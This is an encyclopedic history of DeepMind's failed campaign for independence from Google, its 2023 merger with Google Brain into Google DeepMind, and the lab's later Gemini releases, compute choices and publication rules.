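# The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind

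## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google, 2014 to 2021

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, the holding company that owns Google. Alphabet formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team inside Google in California. For most of the years between the purchase and the merger, DeepMind's founders tried to take the lab out of Google and put it under a board that Google did not control. The effort ended in April 2021.

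Most of what the public knows about that campaign comes from a few journalists. Hal Hodson described the legal terms of the sale in 2019 in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist. Parmy Olson broke the story of the failed talks in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 and later wrote a book about it. Both relied heavily on unnamed insiders. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) is the most detailed history. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with DeepMind's chief executive, the principal witness, and also drew on people who had fallen out with him, but his account still tilts towards the chief executive's memory of events.

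### The founders and the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis, a former junior chess champion and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, ran the company. Legg, a researcher Hassabis had met in London, was chief scientist. Suleyman, an entrepreneur, looked for practical uses for the research. Their goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) recalled that this was then "a very unfashionable area".

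DeepMind had difficulty raising money because its field was unfashionable, it had no product or revenue, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. The investor Peter Thiel's firm put in more than $2 million in early 2011, and Elon Musk put in about $8 million in 2013. According to a LessWrong forum review of Mallaby's history, Thiel had lost interest in investing further by late 2012. Several buyers then came forward. Musk offered Tesla stock. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, understood this, and Google could credibly promise enough computing power to train AI models.

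Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It has never disclosed the price, which press reports have put at between about $400 million and $650 million. As part of the deal, the founders got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology and would keep DeepMind's work out of weapons and surveillance.

Hodson reported that the ethics board was backed by a contract. According to 9to5Google's summary of his article, this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. Futurism took this to mean that the technology could stay with Hassabis and his team instead of becoming another Google product. This was a remarkable concession for a buyer, but Google probably gave up little at the time. The clause, as Hodson described it, concerned AGI, and some of his own sources doubted that DeepMind would ever create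 it. The clause offered much less protection for the systems that DeepMind was likely to build in the next few years. DeepMind and Google could also easily have disagreed about when a system counted as AGI.

### The SpaceX meeting and Project Mario

In August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with guests including Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Four months later, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit rival, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the *Book review*, that the two men had come as guests in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

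This is Hassabis's account, and Musk's was different. Musk had been warning for some time about a single company controlling AI, and in 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind wanted to build "one mind to rule the world". In both accounts, the board ran into trouble because DeepMind wanted outsiders with enough stature to stand up to Google, and such people also had the money and connections to start their own laboratory.

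In August 2015, Google announced a reorganisation under a new holding company, Alphabet. Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Google, and Page moved up to run Alphabet. Businesses outside Google's core, such as self-driving cars, became "other bets", with their own leaders and some independence. This gave DeepMind's founders a chance to seek more independence. Mallaby describes an offer to spin DeepMind out as a separate company with its own board, and an effort to do so, code-named Project Mario.

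Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, was among the executives who opposed DeepMind's independence, according to people who knew of the discussions. The executives argued that AI was too strategically important to let go and that DeepMind was poorly suited to being a separate company. DeepMind's only customer was Google, whereas a self-driving car company could expect many kinds of customers.

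The founders nonetheless got as far as a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the lawyers draft the contracts, and it usually does not oblige anyone to complete the deal. DeepMind reached that stage twice and never got beyond it.

### How the new company would have worked

The plan gave DeepMind a nine-member board, called the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority took five votes, so no group could pass anything alone. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members agreed, they could outvote the independents six to three. If they disagreed, the independents would decide the vote, because each side would need two of them to win.

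Control of the board therefore depended on who appointed the three independent members. If Alphabet picked all three, it could expect to win votes six to three and keep control of DeepMind. If DeepMind picked them, Alphabet would have been funding a lab it could not direct. Each company might instead have named one independent member and agreed on the third, which would probably have split the other votes four to four, with the third member breaking the tie. If both companies had to approve every candidate, either could have kept the seats empty by refusing them all, leaving the board deadlocked at three votes each. Deadlock would have favored Alphabet because it already owned DeepMind and existing arrangements would have stayed in place.

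Even a mild bias among the independents would have mattered a lot. If each of them sided with Alphabet 60% of the time and decided separately, Alphabet would have won about 65% of the disputes. At 70%, it would have won 78%.

The board's second weakness was that Alphabet, if it remained the only shareholder, could remove directors who displeased it. In an ordinary British company, a simple majority of shareholders' votes is normally enough to remove a director. DeepMind sought to avoid this by having no shareholders.

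The founders called their proposed structure a global interest company. It would have had no shareholders and paid no dividends, and a charter would have bound it to its mission. In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Olson said that the model resembled a non-governmental organisation or a United Nations body, with an ethics board to govern it if it ever reached AGI. The founders approached people of the rank of Barack Obama and Al Gore, as well as people connected to the UN and to universities, and Olson says that some agreed to serve.

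As with the 3-3-3 board, we can ask who would have had the last word under this design. With no shareholders, nobody could have sold the company, taken out its profits or dismissed its directors for failing to make any. But somebody has to choose new directors when the old ones retire, and if the board chooses them, its first members can pass on their outlook for decades. Somebody also has to be able to enforce the charter. Shareholders sometimes sue over a breach because they have money at stake, but if a charter protects humanity in general, there may be nobody with the standing or the motive to sue. The company would also have needed a lot of money every year, and if most of it came from Alphabet, Alphabet could have threatened to stop paying, regardless of the charter.

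### Outside money, Aviemore and the second term sheet

Pichai objected to the plan on the grounds that AI was increasingly central to Google's products. Google had its own deep-learning team in Google Brain, where Jeff Dean was a leading figure, but that was little reason to let DeepMind go. The *Book review* says that Mallaby documents considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, with Pichai seeming rather short-sighted about what AI could become. In the reviewer's reading, Google's founders understood AI's potential better but were no longer active enough in the company to offset his influence.

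According to Mallaby, DeepMind's leaders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting two years earlier, pledged $1 billion of it. Hassabis needed backers who could invest that much, and there were few of them.

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, or about $660 million, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about seven and a half years. But DeepMind's costs kept growing, and its British filings show that by 2024 it had spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. The revenue that reduced its losses came from other parts of Google, so an independent DeepMind would have had to keep Google as a customer or find new ones. One possible source of outside revenue was an AI system for financial trading, which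 DeepMind began exploring in 2015, at first in talks with the asset manager BlackRock. More than twenty researchers and engineers worked on the project before it petered out.

In June 2017, at a retreat in Aviemore in the Scottish Highlands, DeepMind's founders told staff that the company would separate from Google, although they had no signed agreement. The announcement probably helped keep employees who were uneasy about working for an advertising company. It also made backing down later more embarrassing, but it gave Alphabet no new reason to sign.

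Negotiations produced another term sheet in 2018, this time with $15 billion in funding over ten years, or an average of $1.5 billion a year. That was more than twice what DeepMind would lose in 2019. On paper, the deal met DeepMind's funding needs better than outside investors could have, but the lab would still have depended on the company it was leaving. This deal also collapsed.

Accounts differ on whether Google ever agreed to let DeepMind go. Olson writes in Next Big Idea Club's *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book, that Hassabis got the company to agree to a spin-out. Others who knew of the talks have said that top executives told him it was out of the question. These accounts could both be true, since several people at Alphabet could approve the idea in principle, while at least two, Pichai and Porat, had strong reasons to reject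 the deal itself. The two unfinished term sheets fit this explanation fairly well.

### Suleyman's departure and the end of the talks

In the spring of 2019, Google closed two oversight bodies in the same month. It cancelled a new external council on AI ethics after an outcry over some of the members. It then dissolved a panel that had been reviewing DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Neither body was the ethics board from the 2014 agreement, but the closures showed how easily Google could shut down a panel that depended on its approval.

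Suleyman left DeepMind in December 2019 for a job at Google. Hassabis announced the move in a warm blog post that credited him with helping to get the company started but gave no reason for his departure. The campaign for independence lost an important advocate. The *Book review* says Suleyman had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, though in the reviewer's opinion he lacked the political skill to get what he wanted. The same month, Page, who had bought DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet. Pichai, who had objected to DeepMind's leaving, replaced him and now ran both Alphabet and Google.

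The talks continued for another sixteen months. In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that they had ended. From then on, the Advanced Technology Review Council, an existing Google body made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that Suleyman, by then at Google, already sat on the council and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. DeepMind therefore had some say in the review of its own research, but far less than three seats in nine would have given it, and the council had no independent members.

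Olson's report did not mention what had become of the original ethics board, which was meant to control AGI. The Verge pointed out that the board's scope and membership had never been clear. This omission is the largest gap between the 2019 and 2021 accounts. Hodson's account suggested that the founders had strong legal leverage. If they did, it did not win them the separation, which is unsurprising if they could use it only after AGI arrived. In 2021, DeepMind publicly described the whole affair as an exploration of "different structures within the Alphabet group" and said that it still had operational autonomy.

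### Why Google kept the lab

Google owned DeepMind and its intellectual property, and controlled the company that employed its researchers. Google would keep all of this if the talks failed, so it could let them run for years. The founders could offer little in exchange for a separation beyond goodwill and perhaps continued access to the research, which Google already had.

Google could not force the founders to stay. If Hassabis, Legg and their best researchers had resigned together, the contracts and the code would have been worth much less. Yet DeepMind never explicitly threatened to leave. Leaving would have meant starting again without the code or Google's compute, and returning to the fundraising that had helped push Hassabis into the sale. Still, several of OpenAI's early people had managed to leave DeepMind. The *Book review* points out that OpenAI and later Anthropic showed that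 an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. This was far less obvious in 2017 than it is now, and a credible threat might still have failed. But without one, Google had no particular reason to hurry or to concede.

According to Olson's report, Google said that independence made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. This is a weak argument by itself, since the money was gone either way. Google stood to lose DeepMind's future value, and Porat's point about strategy and Pichai's about products both amount to this concern. DeepMind was a gamble in 2014, but it looked like an asset after its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. Each such success strengthened the founders' belief that the technology needed independent control and made Google less likely to grant it.

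### Hassabis's verdict on governance

Hassabis has since concluded that safety does not depend on governance structures. If he is right, the failure of Project Mario did not matter very much, because safety depends on having careful people take part in the company's decisions. Some evidence supports him. After the only outside safety board meeting we know about, two of the guests backed a competitor. OpenAI started with the kind of non-profit structure that DeepMind wanted and, as Olson told Hendrix, became more of a for-profit business as its costs rose. Olson suspects that the need for capital might have defeated any structure. Staying inside Google also eventually gave Hassabis more power, since the 2023 merger put him in charge of both labs.

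This conclusion is also convenient for Hassabis, who lost the fight for independence and still works for Google. The obvious test of it is the pledge about weapons that he secured when Google bought DeepMind. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported in 2025 that the pledge "is no more", and that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Google had by then removed the section on military uses from its published AI principles. Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that the benefits must "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". After Google agreed to wider military use of its models, the essay *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* called the history of the sale "a cautionary tale".

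A 3-3-3 board might also have dropped the ban. Alphabet would have needed two independent members to agree, and in the political climate of 2025 it might well have found them. But it would have had to persuade someone outside the company, and the board would have had to vote. Instead, a company policy replaced the founders' promise, and the company then rewrote that policy. Hassabis was involved in the decision, or close to it, and has said he found the change acceptable. This complicates his verdict, because a restriction that depends on one person's influence lasts only while he keeps his position and his opinion and the parent company keeps listening to him. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and his successor in the daily running of the lab reports to Pichai, according to Fortune (2026). *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*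 (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people who know his thinking as saying that he was not forced out. Even so, the founders' influence over the lab now depends on a different set of jobs, which Alphabet can also redefine.

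## Two rival labs and the decision to merge them in April 2023

When the independence talks ended in April 2021, Alphabet still had two large AI laboratories. They studied many of the same problems and used the same company's computers but had different bosses.

### How the labs differed

Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and helped build its search engine, co-founded Google Brain in California in 2011. The lab later became part of Google Research, the division he led. Its researchers worked inside Google, which would use their results. They wrote TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI models. In 2017, Google researchers, several of them from Brain, invented the transformer, the neural-network design that ChatGPT later used.

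DeepMind worked from London, eight hours ahead of California. According to Patel's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Google ran it as a separate company inside Alphabet. Its best-known work was in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and in science, where its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins. Bloomberg reporters Alba and Love (2023) wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. This was a little unfair, since DeepMind's speech generator WaveNet went into Google's voice assistant, but the two labs did have different priorities.

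Brain was not safe from layoffs, even though it was closer to Google's products than DeepMind was. In December 2022, a Brain researcher who was worried about the future of their job drafted *Why did Google Brain exist?* (Modern Descartes, 2023), an essay on whether the original reasons for having the team still held. Google laid the researcher off the following month.

### The evidence for a rivalry

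The best available evidence is about the labs' separation more than any hostility between them. In a 2026 conversation transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean said Google had been splitting its best ideas and its compute across research teams that "weren't really collaborating". Each lab also published its own large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. These facts are consistent with the two labs being on good terms.

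The reports of hostility between DeepMind and Google rely on unnamed sources. In March 2023 The Information ran a headline saying that Google and DeepMind would "Pause Grudges" to chase OpenAI. Ynetnews' *AI wars*, summarising that report, described years of hostility and disagreements, mostly about ethical oversight. DeepMind's founders had been negotiating with Google's executives about oversight, so some of the hostility was probably between DeepMind and Google's management rather than between the two groups of researchers. A later report from The Information, quoted in Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI*, said that the labs had distinct cultures and code. Separate code is an obstacle even when researchers get on well, because they may have to rebuild the other lab's methods before they can use them.

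Some of the leaders had known each other since before Google bought DeepMind, when Dean flew to London with colleagues, sat through a day of talks and then asked to see the code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher who later became one of its leaders, took him through it file by file. Dean told this story with Kavukcuoglu beside him at an event to promote Google's models, so it is not neutral evidence about the years that followed. Still, it suggests that the labs' troubles came more from how Google had organised them than from a personal feud between the two men.

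### Chinchilla and PaLM

In spring 2022, for example, the two labs published overlapping work on language models within about a week of each other. DeepMind described Chinchilla at the end of March, and Google Research announced PaLM on 4 April.

The amount of computation needed to train such a model depends largely on how many parameters it has and how many tokens it learns from. Parameters are the adjustable values inside the model, which are set during training. Tokens are pieces of text, usually words or parts of words. For every token, each parameter is used in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total.

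| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google Research | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

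PaLM took more than four times as much compute as Chinchilla, yet it learned from a little over half as much text. (The formula is approximate. DeepMind's own count for Gopher was 5.76 × 10²³, close to Chinchilla's total.)

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Earlier work from OpenAI had suggested that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla team trained more than 400 models of different sizes and analysed the results in three ways. All three analyses indicated that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, so each should increase roughly 3.2 times with ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher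 but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

By that rule, PaLM was far too large for its amount of training text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on about 2.9 trillion tokens. Training all 540 billion parameters at that ratio would have required 10.8 trillion tokens and about fourteen times the compute. PaLM also had nearly eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla, which made every answer much more expensive to produce, a serious drawback for a company that might want to put the model into a search engine.

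Google's engineers had committed to their approach to PaLM before DeepMind's Chinchilla paper came out, and the rest of the field, including DeepMind with Gopher, had made the same choice. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported using 6,144 of Google's AI chips, and at the efficiency they gave, the run would have lasted about a month or more. Closer contact between the two labs would have helped only if DeepMind had shared early results while the PaLM team was still choosing a model size. The labs do seem to have exchanged some information, because the PaLM announcement already compared the model with Chinchilla.

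PaLM beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. A badly proportioned model can still outperform a better-proportioned one if its developer spends enough on it. PaLM was also a trial of Pathways, Google's new system for training one model across several clusters of chips (Synced, 2022). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training error on a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

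Judged by compute alone, the case for a merger looks weaker than Google's executives later made it sound. Adding the compute for Gopher and Chinchilla to PaLM's would have increased PaLM's budget by about 46%, enough under DeepMind's rule to train a model about a fifth larger on about a fifth more text. Two labs could also test different ideas, while a single lab that trusted the older rule might have put everything into one oversized model and learned of the mistake later. But two labs had to pay twice for engineers, data preparation and failed experiments, none of which appears in the table, and the compute needed to compete was rising quickly.

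### ChatGPT, the code red and Dean's memo

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, reportedly advised Pichai to bring the two labs closer together before ChatGPT existed. The crisis that led Google to act on the idea began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", an internal emergency, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," in a passage quoted in the *Book review*, and added that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked their tanks on the lawn".

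At first the labs responded separately. *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), an interview from February 2023, reported that DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT. Google was preparing its own chatbot, Bard, which it opened to the public on 21 March. This was clearer duplication than Chinchilla and PaLM, because both labs were now trying to match the same product at the same time.

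Dean made his case for a single effort in a half-page memo. By his account, he argued that it was silly to divide people and compute between competing projects, and that an extremely capable model would need everyone working on it together. He has said that Google should probably release the memo, but so far the public has only his description, which he gave three years later, after the merger had produced several generations of models. That description is consistent with what he told an audience in 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, reported him saying that the merger let Google pool its compute for one large project "rather than multiple fragmented efforts".

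Hassabis gives the same reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, quotes him as saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two projects at the frontier. Speaking to Big Technology, he also mentioned the number of people such projects need. The Information's sources had already named compute as the reason for the truce in March 2023, before executives had a merger to defend as a technical necessity.

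### Gemini began before the merger

The labs' joint plan reportedly went to the board, and work started before the formal merger. The plan was to build Gemini, a family of models that would handle images, sound and other kinds of data as well as text. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with Dean, says it began in early 2023. In March, The Decoder's *Gemini*, citing The Information, reported that work had begun in recent weeks, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT. It also reported that the project was using tens of thousands of Google's chips.

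Google's official history gives a different impression. Its post about the name (Google, 2024) describes the April merger first and then presents Gemini as the new team's first mission. Dean disliked the project's working title, Titan, and suggested Gemini, Latin for "twins", in a comment on a shared document. The twins were the Brain and DeepMind teams. The name also recalled NASA's Project Gemini, which prepared the way for the Moon landings. Dean explains in the post that Google "wanted to bring our teams working on language modeling closer together". The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name* has a blunter version of this remark, which begins "because we had different teams working on" language models.

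Under pressure from OpenAI, the two labs had agreed before the merger to build one model and share chips for it, so Gemini would probably have existed in some form without a merger. But a joint project would have required two managers to agree on whose code to use, which experiments to fund and who got the next batch of chips. Either manager could have delayed the work, and the labs were used to working separately. The merger gave most of those decisions to one person.

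### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai and Hassabis each wrote to staff on 20 April, and the company published both messages. In his, posted on Google's blog, Pichai said that the new unit would combine DeepMind with "the Brain team from Google Research" and develop more capable AI "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis would be chief executive of Google DeepMind and lead work on the most capable general systems. Google Research would continue without Brain, under Manyika, and keep working on subjects such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.

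In the message published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis told staff that the unit needed to move faster and simplify how it made decisions. A new scientific board, led by Kavukcuoglu and with members from both labs, would oversee the direction of research. This was an internal committee, unrelated to the independent board that DeepMind's founders had wanted. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Brain, would join the research leadership and report to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins, who had run products at Google Research, became vice president of product. Hassabis also wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", which is consistent with Gemini's earlier start.

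The two public accounts of Dean's new job are harder to reconcile, though both are probably accurate. Pichai called it an "elevated role" in which Dean would be Google's chief scientist, report directly to him, serve both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and lead the most important technical projects, starting with the new models. Alba and Love reported that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams, citing two unnamed people whom Google had not authorised to discuss the matter. Dean had a grander title, but the researchers who had worked under him now had a different boss. He kept technical influence because he led Gemini jointly with Vinyals, but he could no longer settle a dispute by giving orders to a whole research division.

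### DeepMind's place in Alphabet's accounts

DeepMind had formally stopped being an "other bet" before the merger. In February 2023, with its fourth-quarter results, Alphabet announced that it would change how it reported DeepMind's costs, starting in the first quarter of that year. The costs moved into "unallocated corporate costs", along with items such as the finance department, philanthropy and certain legal fines. In the quarterly filing that made the change, Alphabet (2023) cited DeepMind's "increasing collaboration" with the rest of the group. On the day of the merger, Alphabet announced in *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023) that the combined Google DeepMind would go into the same category from the second quarter.

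Other Bets is a heading in Alphabet's accounts, though the label had sounded like a form of independence. The filing defines it as a combination of businesses too small to report individually, and elsewhere as all the businesses that are not part of Google. Investors can find the revenue and losses of these businesses under the heading, but it gives none of them a board, a charter or a right to refuse instructions. Some other bets, such as the self-driving car company Waymo, brought in outside investors, who can negotiate for a say in how a company is run, but DeepMind never completed a deal of that kind.

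The change did make DeepMind harder for outsiders to follow. Alphabet's unallocated costs were $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2023, against $338 million a year earlier, but little can be learned about DeepMind from that increase, because the newer figure included large charges for layoffs and closed offices, and Alphabet had restated the older one to include DeepMind too. After April, investors could not separate the cost of the merged lab from the rest.

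### Who took over whom

Many people saw the merger as the end of DeepMind's separate existence. The Verge's *Inside Google's AI culture clash* quoted a joke that DeepMind was "the only company to ever be acquired by Google twice". The new accounting and the unit's purpose both support this view. DeepMind had spent years trying to leave Google, and its job was now to supply Google's products. Hassabis told Mallaby that DeepMind now had to move "from science to engineering, from research to products", and that this was difficult. When Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title in August 2026, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees saw the change as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit.

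To people in Brain, the merger could look like a takeover by DeepMind. The new unit kept DeepMind's name and dropped Brain's, and a DeepMind executive led its scientific board. SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain AI research groups* (2023) correctly described a leadership team drawn from both groups, but DeepMind's people held the two most senior research posts. However, Hassabis did not receive all of Google's AI research. Manyika kept a large part of it, and Hassabis's own message described the product divisions as collaborators. Hassabis gained hundreds of researchers and a much stronger claim on Google's compute, and in exchange he accepted the company's priorities more fully than before.

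This looks to me like an acquisition in which the buyer put the acquired company's management in charge of its own staff.

Making Hassabis chief executive was also probably the easiest way to persuade DeepMind's staff to stay. The Verge's *Google is gearing up for a big culture clash* pointed out that rival firms were offering jobs to Google's AI researchers, and DeepMind's staff would have had an obvious reason to consider those offers if Pichai had placed them under a manager from Brain.

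## Products, publication rules and leadership after the merger

Google DeepMind released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. The table lists the main releases since then. It omits Google's smaller, cheaper Flash models, except Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was the first model of its generation.

| Model | First release | Months since the previous row | Who could use it at first |
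|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | – | The public, though the largest version came two months later |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 2 | Selected developers and business customers |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 10 | The public, as an experimental version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3 | Developers and paying subscribers |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 8 | The public |
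| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 | The public, as a preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 7 | Selected cybersecurity partners |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1 | Selected users |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | Under 1 | Developers and paying subscribers |

Up to Argon, Google followed each new generation with an upgrade two or three months later, then released the next generation seven to ten months after that. Generations came about twelve, eleven and ten months apart, so the lab sped up slightly, although Google decides what counts as a new generation. Before Gemini, thirteen months had passed between PaLM and PaLM 2. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up their releases over these years without merging, so the faster pace is weak evidence that the merger helped.

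### Gemini 3's lead and the model that never came out

Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its competitors. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was the first Gemini model to go into Google Search on its launch day. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals and that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in late 2025.

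The lead did not last. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model never came out. On 21 July it instead released three smaller models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, and hinted at Gemini 4, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). By August, 3.6 Flash was Google's strongest model on the overall index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but it trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

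Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab had given too little priority to coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. The merger may have made the mistake worse. With two separate labs, one might have focused on coding while the other worked on chat, whereas the merged lab had one main programme and one set of priorities. But OpenAI and Anthropic also concentrated their efforts and did not neglect coding. Google's dependence on search seems at least as important in the engineers' account, and it would have shaped the company's priorities however its labs were organised.

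Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, cited a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests, which Google called inaccurate. Outside test results were more favourable. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scored 53 points on the overall index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and lost it within three weeks.

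By 18 November Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The newest, Neon, ranked third on the index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On a separate coding-agent index, it scored 59 against 58 for the two Claude models compared, at roughly half their cost per task. Google had therefore closed most of the coding gap within a few months of its engineers' complaints. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* lists another of the four, Hydrogen, as open to everyone in the Gemini app and Google Search, and records new Gemini 4 voice models on 2 December.

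### Tying research to products

In an April 2023 message to staff, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis said the new unit would create "the next generation of AI breakthroughs and products". The allocation of chips was the clearest change in how researchers worked.

At Google Brain, each researcher had one credit for computing time, and people could pool their credits behind an idea they liked. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who later co-led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, described this system to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview released in February 2025. For Gemini, managers mostly decided who got chips. Shazeer thought that this produced more collaboration and fewer cases of "five groups of people all building the same thing", but that it also gave every group a reason to claim its project was going well, even if the idea had failed. He expected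 the lab to mix the two methods in future.

In October 2024 Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app, formerly called Bard, from another division into Google DeepMind. Hassabis now led both the people who trained the models and the people who ran the app, so complaints from users could reach the researchers faster. The move also made him responsible for a consumer product. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

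After the merger, former employees told the European technology site Sifted that it was unclear what would happen to foundational work far from any product. Three years later, the evidence is mixed. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold2 paper over the preceding year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, while others went to scientific work on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

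According to Tech Brew, CNBC reported that Google's researchers were also frustrated to see the company sell computing power to other AI labs, including Anthropic, while their own projects did not have enough. The main argument for the merger was that even Google lacked the resources for two frontier projects, yet by 2026 it was helping to supply a second one at a competitor. Google had a sound commercial reason, since Anthropic pays for the chips, but the shortage inside the lab was partly Google's choice.

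### From open publication to embargoes

Google began to restrict publication before the merger. In February 2023 Dean, who then ran Google Research, reportedly told his researchers to hold back papers on new AI work until Google had turned the work into a product. The Washington Post revealed the policy in May. Engström (2023), who summarised the report for the Swedish site Feber, described the policy as a reversal of Google's earlier habit of publishing research before building products from it. Dean had no authority over DeepMind at the time, so the rule applied to Brain and the rest of his division.

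OpenAI did something similar in March 2023, when it published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition as one of the reasons. The two companies had become more secretive within about a month of each other, and neither had merged any labs by then.

The merged lab's own rules came to light in April 2025, when the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists. By their account, a paper on generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and other material) now had to pass several hurdles:

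1. The lab decided whether the paper was "strategic", meaning that it could help a competitor.
2. If so, the authors had to wait six months before publishing.
3. They also had to get past a stricter internal review and, in many cases, persuade more colleagues that the paper should come out at all.
4. The lab could still block it.

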